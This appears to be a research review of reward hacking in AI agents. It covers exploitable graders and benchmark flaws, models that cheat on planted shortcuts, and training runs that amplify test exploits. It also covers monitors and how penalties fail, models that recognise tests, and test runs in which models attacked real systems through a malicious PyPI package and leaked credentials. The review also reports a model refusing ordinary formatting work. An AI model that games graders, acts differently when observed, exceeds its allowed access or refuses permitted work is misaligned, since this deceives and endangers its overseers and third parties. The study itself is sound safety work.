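Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA failed to transfer, because its agent did worse than the unoptimized one when they introduced the new tasks. Across all 22 tasks, GEPA's agent succeeded in 24 attempts and the unoptimized agent in 25. On the new tasks alone, the gap was three attempts. Neither difference would be convincing by itself. The prompt is better evidence, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and most of the added text was lessons about individual tasks.

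Meta Harness's first change made the agent better at recognizing when a command had finished and at handling malformed tool calls, which helped on the new tasks. Its second change, which condensed long terminal output, coincided with a fall from 30 successes to 26.

RELAI-VCL led in every comparison the paper reports, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to its rule against breaking tasks that already work. The rule is sensible, since a narrow trick for one task is more likely to interfere with another. But the experiment doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the optimizers also differed in what they could edit, and Meta Harness did slightly better on the new tasks without the rule. Wang and colleagues also work for RELAI, which makes RELAI-VCL. The results are stronger evidence for testing optimizers on later tasks than for any ranking of the three.

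### Editing the environment without a grader

An optimizer can also change an agent's environment. In *ENVOPT* (Li, Mao et al., 2026), a research agent reorganized environments such as a company's messages, files and databases. It could build an index, convert spreadsheets to text or add a search tool. The goal was to make another agent's work cheaper without lowering its success rate.

To stop the research agent from writing the answers into the environment, Li and colleagues gave it training tasks without graders. They used a separate validation set with graders to decide when to stop the search, and a test set for the final results. On AutomationBench, a set of office tasks, the cost of running Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 73% and its success rate rose from 2.3% to 16.7%. The same environment cut the cost of running the stronger Claude Opus 5 by 68%, with little change in its success rate.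 The benefit to a different model suggests that the changes were mostly real improvements in how the information was arranged.

Without graders, however, the research agent had to judge for itself whether cheaper answers were still good. On a benchmark of workers' files, it sometimes replaced the hidden grader with another proxy, either answer length or keyword matches. Cost was easy to measure exactly but quality wasn't, so an edit that saved money by making answers worse could look like a success. These proxies often led to worse results on held-out tasks. Li and colleagues noticed the problem in the validation results and changed the agent's instructions to prevent it.

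Other mistakes show why the later checks mattered. In a software project, the research agent added a test that rejected a particular piece of code. This saved time on one batch of training tasks, but in the next batch the test rejected some correct repairs, and the working agent spent effort getting around it. In a database environment, a tool split commands at every semicolon, including those inside quoted text. The fault was present from the first step but stayed hidden until the fifth because the working agent blamed its own commands, and it raised costs throughout that time.

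The validation set revealed the bad substitutes because it had real graders. Li and colleagues used it to rewrite the instructions and decide when to stop, so only the separate test set could give an independent estimate.

### Changing weights, selecting outputs and editing prompts

Agents in these experiments retrained models, chose random seeds that happened to score well, and rewrote instructions. Wahi compares three ways of exploiting a faulty score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and editing a prompt that the model reuses.

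Selecting the best of $n$ outputs can return only what the model already produces, and it shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 0.6 for 4 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. A flaw that appears in one output in 10,000 has a 1% chance of turning up among 100 samples and a 63% chance among 10,000, so more sampling exposes rarer errors in the grader. Changing the weights can make such an output common without any sampling. Prompt edits are easy to read and undo, but a single line can alter every later answer.

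Wahi uses a small calculation to show that the relative danger of weight changes, prompt edits and other methods depends on where the grader errs. The calculation has five possible outputs, and the average true quality starts at 0.31. One grader overrates two rare, poor outputs. Another overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The table shows how true quality changes as each method optimizes the grader's score, using simple formulas in place of real models.

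| Method | Rare outputs overrated: best quality reached | Rare outputs overrated: final quality | Common output overrated: final quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible change, standing for weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best of up to 4,096 samples | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited change, standing for prompts | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under the first grader, the limited method can't move far enough to concentrate on the rare bad outputs, so it keeps nearly all its gains. Selection does best with 8 samples and ruins the result with thousands. Under the second grader, the limited method can easily reach the error, so it does almost as badly as the others. This constructed example shows that the ranking of the methods isn't fixed, but its numbers don't estimate how often any of this happens in practice.

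Wahi also cites a production system described in another paper by the same author. After its prompt was revised to use vocabulary that a judging model accepted more often, the share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. Anyone could read the new prompt, but only a separate measurement of the defects showed that precision had not improved.

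Developers often combine prompting, selection and training. A new prompt may make a faulty kind of answer more common, selection then favours it, and training on the selected answers builds it into the weights. The KL limit on selection applies only to the change from the prompted model, so a team that checks only the selection step will miss any change the prompt made.

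## Flawed graders, how common they are and what training on them does

A grader can accept wrong work, as the three date tests accept a lookup table. It can also reject correct work, such as when a test requires a function name that the instruction never mentions. In 2026, auditors found both errors in widely used benchmarks and training sets. Their estimates of how common the errors are vary from about 1% to more than half, mostly because they counted different things.

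### Asking models for exploits

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. They told three leading models to get full marks without doing the task, but didn't show them the graders' code. A judging model, with people auditing its decisions, confirmed exploits on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some tasks had several unrelated exploits, so fixing one would have left the others.

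The researchers asked for exploits, so the audit measures how many graders are weak, not how often an agent would cheat without being asked.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used a more exact check on coding tasks. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes with a reference fix, the change the project adopted. Rajan counted a task as hackable only if its tests accepted a patch (a set of code changes) that behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, averaged over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The 49 tasks come from only two projects, so they are a poor sample of the benchmark's other 451 tasks.

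Comparing patches with the reference fix avoids counting correct patches as exploits. When Rajan didn't show the attacker the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that same fix, because the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix isn't necessarily wrong, since the issue may leave some behaviour open. Sonnet 5.5 found patches that differed from the reference fix on an input the issue described, but only for 21.8% of the tasks.

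In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for weaknesses in a benchmark's code. It found 219 flaws in eight classes and reached a near-perfect score on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task.

| Class | What is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
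| Leaked answers | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs code or data that the agent supplies |
| Judge manipulation | Text in an answer can steer a judging model |
| Weak text matching | The right keywords are enough to pass |
| Logic gaps | The checks cover something easier than the task |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on output that the agent can influence |
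| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need |

Not every flaw is exploitable by itself. Unneeded internet access, for example, does little harm if nothing useful is online.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) classifies the graders of nine benchmarks and finds that most compare real results with the truth, while only one checks just the form of an answer or the agent's own report. This can be true of the same benchmarks as the bleaker findings above, because a grader can check the right thing in a place where the agent can interfere. Graders can also have simple logic gaps. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites an earlier report that τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, counted empty responses as successes.

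### Wrong work that passed without an attack

Rajan also examined solutions that agents had produced in the ordinary way. The SWE-smith training set includes 5,016 recorded attempts that its makers used to train a coding model, having kept each one because it passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches whose text differed from the reference fix. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue described. A reviewing model classified 6.9% as wrong fixes, including one that handled the test's exact value as a special case and one that dropped security checks from an authorization service. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the share classified as wrong was 5.4%. No person reviewed these cases, and a second model's review is consistent with anything from 6.4% to 10.5% for SWE-smith.

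The shares were smaller on public leaderboards. For DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, a model judged 12 of 1,344 passing solutions (0.9%) wrong, although attacks had succeeded on 9 of the benchmark's 112 tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2, the model judged 4 of 142 (3%) wrong, although Zeng and colleagues had found exploits for more than half the tasks in version 2.0. An agent that can do a task has less need to exploit the grader, so a weak grader's results are often still correct.

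In a different audit, which Rajan summarizes, TestJack wrote new tests for 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks and rejected a much higher share, 34.4%. It kept any new test that the reference solution passed, but such a test can still require something specific to the reference, so the rejected attempts may include many correct ones. Of the 169 patches in the SWE-smith data that differed on a described input, the reviewing model judged 91 harmless.

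Part of the disagreement comes from merging three separate claims: that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it, and that using it raised the score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) check each claim in 2,385 existing runs on 15 benchmarks. They report shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of the runs on Frontier Science and on 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research tasks. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00, but this range is not the average inflation on a benchmark.

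Some of these agents broke no rule. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to find an efficient network for sorting numbers. It submitted the best design, which was already public, without searching for one itself, and received full marks. The answer was correct, but the score was not evidence that the agent could discover such a design.

### Correct work that fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, which mostly found tests that reject correct solutions. The tasks were those that OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so they aren't a random sample. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description omitted. One set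 of tests loads a function by a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair can fail before the tests check it.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. It equals 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark of 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that tests accept wrong solutions, but its main finding was that tests reject correct ones.

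A curriculum that favours tasks with low solve rates selects tasks the same way OpenAI did. As agents improve, tasks whose graders reject correct work therefore make up a growing share of the curriculum, as coin-toss tasks do.

Memorization can also turn such failures into passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was missing from the task description, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its reasoning. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce reference fixes or exact task details for some of the problems. A model that has seen the answer can therefore meet an unstated requirement that an equally able model would miss.

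OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those received a closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers, five to a task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The problems were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Letting incomplete fixes pass was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents.

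The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An 80.3% rate means 587 solved tasks, but the engineers called all but 482 tasks broken, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks with a faulty description or grader. Some of those solutions may have been correct, since a broken task can still be solvable, but the pass rate doesn't show which ones.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that looks for such contradictions before any agent attempts the task. A language model, helped by fixed automatic checks, compares the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings with one another.

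### Cheating that nobody asked for

Researchers can measure unprompted cheating by planting a shortcut and recording whether an agent takes it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues did this in text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). They hid solution files, left bugs in the games' code, and exposed files that revealed or altered an opponent's instructions. Software recorded each use of a shortcut, so nobody had to interpret the agent's behaviour afterwards. Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%. It was 34.8% for the bugs and 3.8% for altering an opponent's instructions.

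In further tests with five of these models, harder games generally led to more cheating. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. Three models also played series of ten word-guessing games, and a model that cheated once in a series almost always cheated again.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 command-line tasks from a revised edition of Terminal-Bench. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and monitored access to it. In one condition they left the task's instructions unchanged, and in another they added a general warning that the environment might allow an unintended solution and that the agent should avoid it.

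| Model | Hack rate without a warning | Hack rate with a general warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% |

When the instruction named the folder and forbade reading it, GPT-5.6 Sol never read it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did in 16.3% of runs. Developers usually can't give such an instruction because they don't know which shortcuts they have left open.

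These rates count opening a file, which isn't always deceptive. A notice in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. But the monitors missed every exploit that didn't involve the folder, so the researchers treat the rates as a lower bound on reward hacking.

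A model's tendency to cheat also varies from test to test. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the specification, four of the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench.

### Three time horizons for one model

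How evaluators score cheating can change a capability estimate more than twentyfold. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent harness. It counted the model as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed.

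| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a model cheats on an attempt, counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have succeeded honestly, and counting it as a success may overstate that ability. Discarding such attempts avoids bias only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but in both studies with planted shortcuts, models cheated more on harder tasks. When METR discarded attempts with cheating, it had no data left on several of the long tasks that matter most for its estimate.

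METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Training with a loophole

One controlled experiment tested what a model learns when its reward comes from a flawed grader, which audits can't show. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming puzzles with a deliberate loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests with its own version. The instructions named the function but didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of attempts.

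In every unprotected training run, the model discovered the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. In later tests, where the function had other names, the trained models cheated in 79% of attempts. In another 14%, they solved the puzzle but replaced the function anyway. Models trained on the same puzzles without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time, so the loophole caused the difference.

Reinforcement learning can amplify an exploit that initially appears in only 0.09% of attempts. At 256 attempts per step, about five attempts in the first 20 steps would use the exploit. The researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization with 16 attempts per puzzle. If one attempt succeeds and the other 15 fail equally, the success gets a weight of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. On a puzzle that the model can't solve, the exploit may be the only success, and training then strongly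 favours it.

The researchers also tried to stop the cheating with a monitor that flagged suspicious solutions. They either subtracted a penalty from a flagged solution's reward or left the solution out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept the later hack rate at about 0%, and leaving flagged solutions out kept it at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that were better at programming than models trained without the loophole, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

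A less accurate monitor sometimes prevented hacking better than a more accurate one. A probe that read the model's activations was right about 80% of the time in training, and penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. When the researchers randomly flipped 10% of a perfect monitor's verdicts, the model still learned to hack in one of three runs. They suggest the probe may have detected early signs of hacking. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits. Penalties based on its verdicts reduced hacking but made the model worse at programming. Excluding the solutions it flagged from training failed to prevent hacking in two of three runs.

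One failure with penalties comes down to arithmetic. A passing solution earned 3 points for correctness and 0.5 for its format, and the penalty for a detected exploit was 3. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits, cheating earns

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. Cheating therefore still pays on puzzles that the model can't solve. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of exploits, the penalty has to exceed $3/d$, or about 3.33 here. A larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags honest work.

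The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable or wanted, then removing that instruction afterwards. This method protected modestly and inconsistently against later cheating. In runs where the model learned to cheat despite a judge or a probe, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. Three runs per method are too few to rank the methods firmly.

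### Training with leaky tests

A replaced test function works on every puzzle, whereas an ordinary gap in a test suite lets through only particular wrong programs on a particular task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such gaps do similar harm. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks. One was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang registered the main analyses in advance, so they could not be chosen afterward for the most striking result.

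After 400 steps, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out tasks than the one trained with the weak tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, even though the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded solutions that the stronger tests rejected and could confirm only about 48% as wrong, so failing the stronger tests did not prove that a solution had a bug.

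The share of wrong programs that earned a reward reached its long-run level within the first training steps. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang takes this as a sign that training selected existing errors and didn't teach the model to exploit the tests. A likely reason is that the wrong programs had little advantage over correct ones, which also pass weak tests. An error that passes the tests on one task seldom helps on another, whereas the Qwen3-4B exploit earned rewards even on tasks the model couldn't solve legitimately.

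Two other small models gave similar results on where the false rewards occurred and how many the programs were really wrong. But the experiments covered only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained for up to 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Zhang cites, deliberately inserted false passes sometimes made training stall or collapse, and the damage depended more on the pattern of false passes than on their overall rate.

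Before training, a developer can identify the tasks where a grader is likely to reward wrong solutions. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards each task later produced. It does not predict how much those rewards will harm the model.

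Training on flawed graders may cause harms beyond poor programming. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to hack its rewards in production coding environments also became misaligned more broadly. Wang, Tian and colleagues survey this research in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) and list deception and faked compliance among the reported effects. They suggest that the model learns to treat the grader as separate from the task and can then carry that habit to other situations.

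In the Anthropic study, penalizing exploits with an accurate monitor reduced the wider misalignment. Inoculation prompting, which changes what the exploit means to the model without removing it from training, also reduced it. The model's understanding of what it is doing therefore seems to matter. Zhang notes that ordinary false passes don't involve cheating in this way, because the wrong programs look like honest attempts. Two graders with the same error rate might then affect a model's disposition very differently, but Zhang didn't measure misalignment, so this is untested.

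### Repair by weaker models

Zeng and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to protect graders against stronger ones. Their method first moves grading to a separate workspace and copies only specified output files into it, so the agent can't alter the grader directly. Luna then reads the grader's code, looks for an exploit and writes a patch to block it. The patch has to pass a review, the patched grader has to accept known honest solutions, and the task has to remain solvable in a fresh attempt. After each accepted patch, Luna looks for another exploit.

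The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of its attempts on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | After separation | After repeated repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attempt succeeds | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints succeeds | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published exploits succeeds | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grader's code succeeds | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

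Repairing the graders made known exploits nearly useless and new ones much harder to find, with little harm to ordinary work. But an attacker that could read the grader's code still succeeded in nearly two thirds of attempts. This matters for public benchmarks, whose graders anyone may be able to read, and for tasks where an agent finds the grader's code while working.

The choice of the 102 tasks also favours the method, because Zeng and colleagues included only tasks that Luna could solve and that had validated honest solutions. If the weaker model can't solve a task, it can't easily check whether a patch has made honest success impossible. Developers most need protection against a stronger agent on these harder tasks.

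Stricter repair can make graders accept fewer attacks but reject more honest work. When the researchers collected attacks first and repaired each grader only once, without checking the patches, attacks made with access to the grader's code succeeded 72.5% of the time and ordinary success fell to 83.0%. With the checks, those figures were 83.3% and 93.8%, so part of the extra security from unchecked repair came from rejecting honest work.

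Without hints, Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks across three collections. After repair, 201 of these withstood three more attacks, which is only limited evidence that they are safe.

Rajan's results show why a model's opinion of a repair is a poor substitute for running it. Of the tests that a language model wrote to block wrong patches, 61.9% also rejected the reference fix. A judging model declared seven tasks repaired when only one was. When Rajan required each new test to accept the reference fix and reject the wrong patch, he obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. This procedure depends on a sound reference fix, but in 15 of the harmless cases from that data, the agent's patch followed the written issue more closely than the reference fix did.

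Some flaws need a new design instead of a patch. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) explains that graders typically run an agent's code in the workspace where the agent has worked, among files and processes it may have changed. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack's repair loop to reduce the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks, but those benchmarks had no fatal design flaws.

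Repairing tasks by hand takes a lot of work and still leaves some open to attack. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or withdrawing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version, and a single round of attacks still succeeded on 23.

Even a perfect repair would leave an agent's disposition unmeasured, because measuring it requires a shortcut that the agent could take.

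## Whether test scores predict behaviour outside the test

Even when a test includes such a shortcut, the developer has to infer from the result how the agent will act in ordinary work. That inference can fail if the agent acts differently when something marks the situation as a test.

### Two policies, one test result

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats whether test scores predict behaviour outside the test as a question of identifiability, meaning whether data of a given kind could ever single out one explanation. The notation $\pi(a\mid h,z)$ means the probability that an agent takes action $a$ given the history $h$ of its work so far and signs $z$ that tend to accompany a test, such as a standard opening instruction.

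The theorem has three premises. The tester observes only a finite set of histories. The agent's policy can depend on $z$. Finally, there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that act identically throughout the test but differently somewhere outside it. Any dataset $D$ that the test could produce is then equally likely under both:

$$\pi(a\mid h,z)=\pi'(a\mid h,z)\ \text{for all tested } h, z \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\pi}(D)=P_{\pi'}(D).$$

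If $\pi$ never cheats and $\pi'$ never cheats when the situation looks like a test, both get full marks.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that crosses a grid containing lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in the deployment layouts. One policy always takes the safe path. Another takes the safe path only where there are many guardrails, and otherwise tries a risky shortcut. In the test layouts, the first policy failed in 0.009% of simulated episodes and the second in 0.008%. In the deployment layouts, the first failed in 0.024% and the second in 48.4%.

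### Which premises are open to dispute

The fact that tests are finite does little by itself to stop them from predicting behaviour elsewhere. Suppose experts secretly inspected a random sample of an agent's ordinary jobs and found no cheating. The theorem would still apply, since a policy that cheats only on some other job would give the same result. But the sample would put an upper limit on how often the agent cheats, which may be enough to make a decision. Evaluation awareness matters because if the agent can recognize the inspected jobs, they no longer represent the rest, and inspecting more of them doesn't help.

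The third premise contains nearly the whole conclusion. Two policies that agree on every tested history produce the same test results, and the proof would hold even if neither policy depended on $z$. Developers need to know whether training is likely to produce the second kind of policy, and a proof that one exists doesn't show how likely that is.

Santos-Grueiro trained a policy that switches between test and deployment to answer the objection that training favours simpler policies. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples to output one label when the opening instruction announced a test and another when it announced deployment. On new prompts with the same two instructions, the model chose the intended label every time. Ordinary training methods can therefore produce a switching policy with a small model and little data. But he trained the model to switch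 directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to switch when nobody intended it.

The model hadn't learned a general concept of testing either. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. Only one of 1,440 reworded deployment instructions produced the deployment label. Testers could easily expose a policy this brittle by varying the wording of the test.

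The theorem also holds the test fixed. A tester who removed the guardrails from a few layouts would have caught the lava-crossing agent quickly. In practice, then, much depends on how well testers can remove the signs of a test, and there is a simple limit on how much a policy can exploit the signs that remain. Let $q$ be the best accuracy anyone could achieve at telling tests from deployment, with equal numbers of each, using only what the agent can observe. For any behaviour $b$,

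$$\lvert P(b\mid \text{test})-P(b\mid \text{deployment})\rvert \le 2q-1 .$$

If the gap between the agent's behaviour in tests and in real work were larger, its behaviour could be used to identify tests more accurately than $q$ allows. At $q=0.5$, the agent must act the same way in both. At $q=0.51$, an agent that never cheats in tests could still cheat in 2% of real jobs. Tests that are almost indistinguishable from real work therefore rule out large differences in behaviour but not rare misconduct. Santos-Grueiro derives a similar bound from information theory.

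### How well models recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, was between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

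The bound also holds with AUROC in place of $q$. An AUROC of 0.89 allows a difference of 78 percentage points, which is hardly a constraint, and models might recognize tests even more reliably if asked in a better way. But the experiment measures only whether models can recognize a test when asked. Without being asked, they may seldom consider whether they are being tested, or may consider it without acting differently.

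Researchers can also count how often a model says, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that this kind of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run focused on capabilities. The rise suggests that a model can start discussing safety tests without being trained on them. However, the result comes from one run, and a model that writes more about its situation may not be any better at recognizing tests. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, that Anthropic reported for the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

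A model's written output is an unreliable guide to what its activations contain. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, to find a direction in each model's activations that separated the two. At the best layer of every model, this direction also distinguished real conversations from prompts in an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to that benchmark stated no awareness of a test. Across individual prompts, the internal signal was almost unrelated to what the model wrote.

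Benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversation in style and subject, so the signal may partly reflect those differences. But in most of the steering experiments, shifting the activations towards the "evaluator" side made the models mention testing more often, so the direction has some connection with the idea of a test. In the two models whose training stages Heidari and colleagues could compare, the signal was already present before fine-tuning and grew stronger after its first stage. A model may therefore begin to learn from ordinary text what tests look like.

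Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Comparing the same tasks in use and in a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tried to find out which features of a test let a model tell that it is being tested. *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers built the tests on Petri, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the users and simulating the results of tool calls. To make the setting more realistic, they copied the tools and working methods of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

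For the comparison, the researchers collected records of their own staff using Claude Code. A language model summarized the task in each record, and the researchers then ran the same tasks in the simulated setting. Because the tasks matched, a model could tell the two sets apart only by signs of the simulation. The researchers also compared the staff records with the sabotage scenarios, which differ in task as well as setting.

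On matched tasks, most models did slightly worse than chance when shown one transcript of each kind and asked to pick out the test. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognize. In their explanations, the models often cited the scenarios' greater sensitivity and higher stakes compared with the staff's everyday coding. The improved simulation had removed many of the other clues, but the models could still recognize these tests by their subject.

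Souly and colleagues argue that it may matter less than it seems if a model suspects it is being tested. A model given equally sensitive tasks in real use would presumably suspect a test there too, and act as it did in the simulation. This argument assumes that the real tasks would look the same as the simulated ones. Today's models seldom get such work, so the researchers have no real examples to compare.

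The results on matched tasks may also depend on which model wrote each transcript. In EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real-use transcripts. Authorship accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the transcripts' "test" scores, and every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. In the matched comparison, all the AISI staff records came from Sonnet 4.5, but each model judged test transcripts it had produced itself. The two Opus models were therefore comparing their own transcripts with Sonnet 4.5's, and differences in style could have raised or lowered their accuracy. Sonnet 4.5 wrote both sets of transcripts it judged, and its accuracy was also near chance, so style alone can't explain the result.

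The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models they tested for it. A judging model flagged a few cases, but people who reviewed a sample found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused tasks, which makes this result less informative, because a model that declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. Sonnet 4.5's refusals did predict its behaviour outside the test. It twice refused to help AISI staff with their actual research, once when asked only to format some text describing the test scenarios. Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they show the same tendency to refuse outside the test.

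How often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of its awareness. In the same study, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5, but it was slightly better at recognizing tests when asked directly. A developer who judged realism by counting these mentions would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was easier to fool.

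Petri adds a selection effect. When the tested model remarks that it may be in a test, the model running the test can rewind the conversation and try something else. The final version of a conversation contains fewer such remarks partly because this procedure discards versions that have them. Souly and colleagues report figures for both the final version and all versions, which makes the effect visible.

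### Tests that turned out to be real

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models harmed real systems during tests. Two of the models had described the real internet as a simulation. People usually worry instead that a model behaves well because it recognizes a test.

All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to extract a hidden piece of information from a target machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Seven runs, involving four models, ended in attacks on real third parties.

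In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security scanners, installed it. One leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout the episode, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

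In July, Anthropic took such statements as evidence of what the models believed, but it now considers that claim too strong. When its researchers showed each result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 without the surrounding context, the copy classified 79% of them as coming from real systems, compared with about 1% in the original run. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

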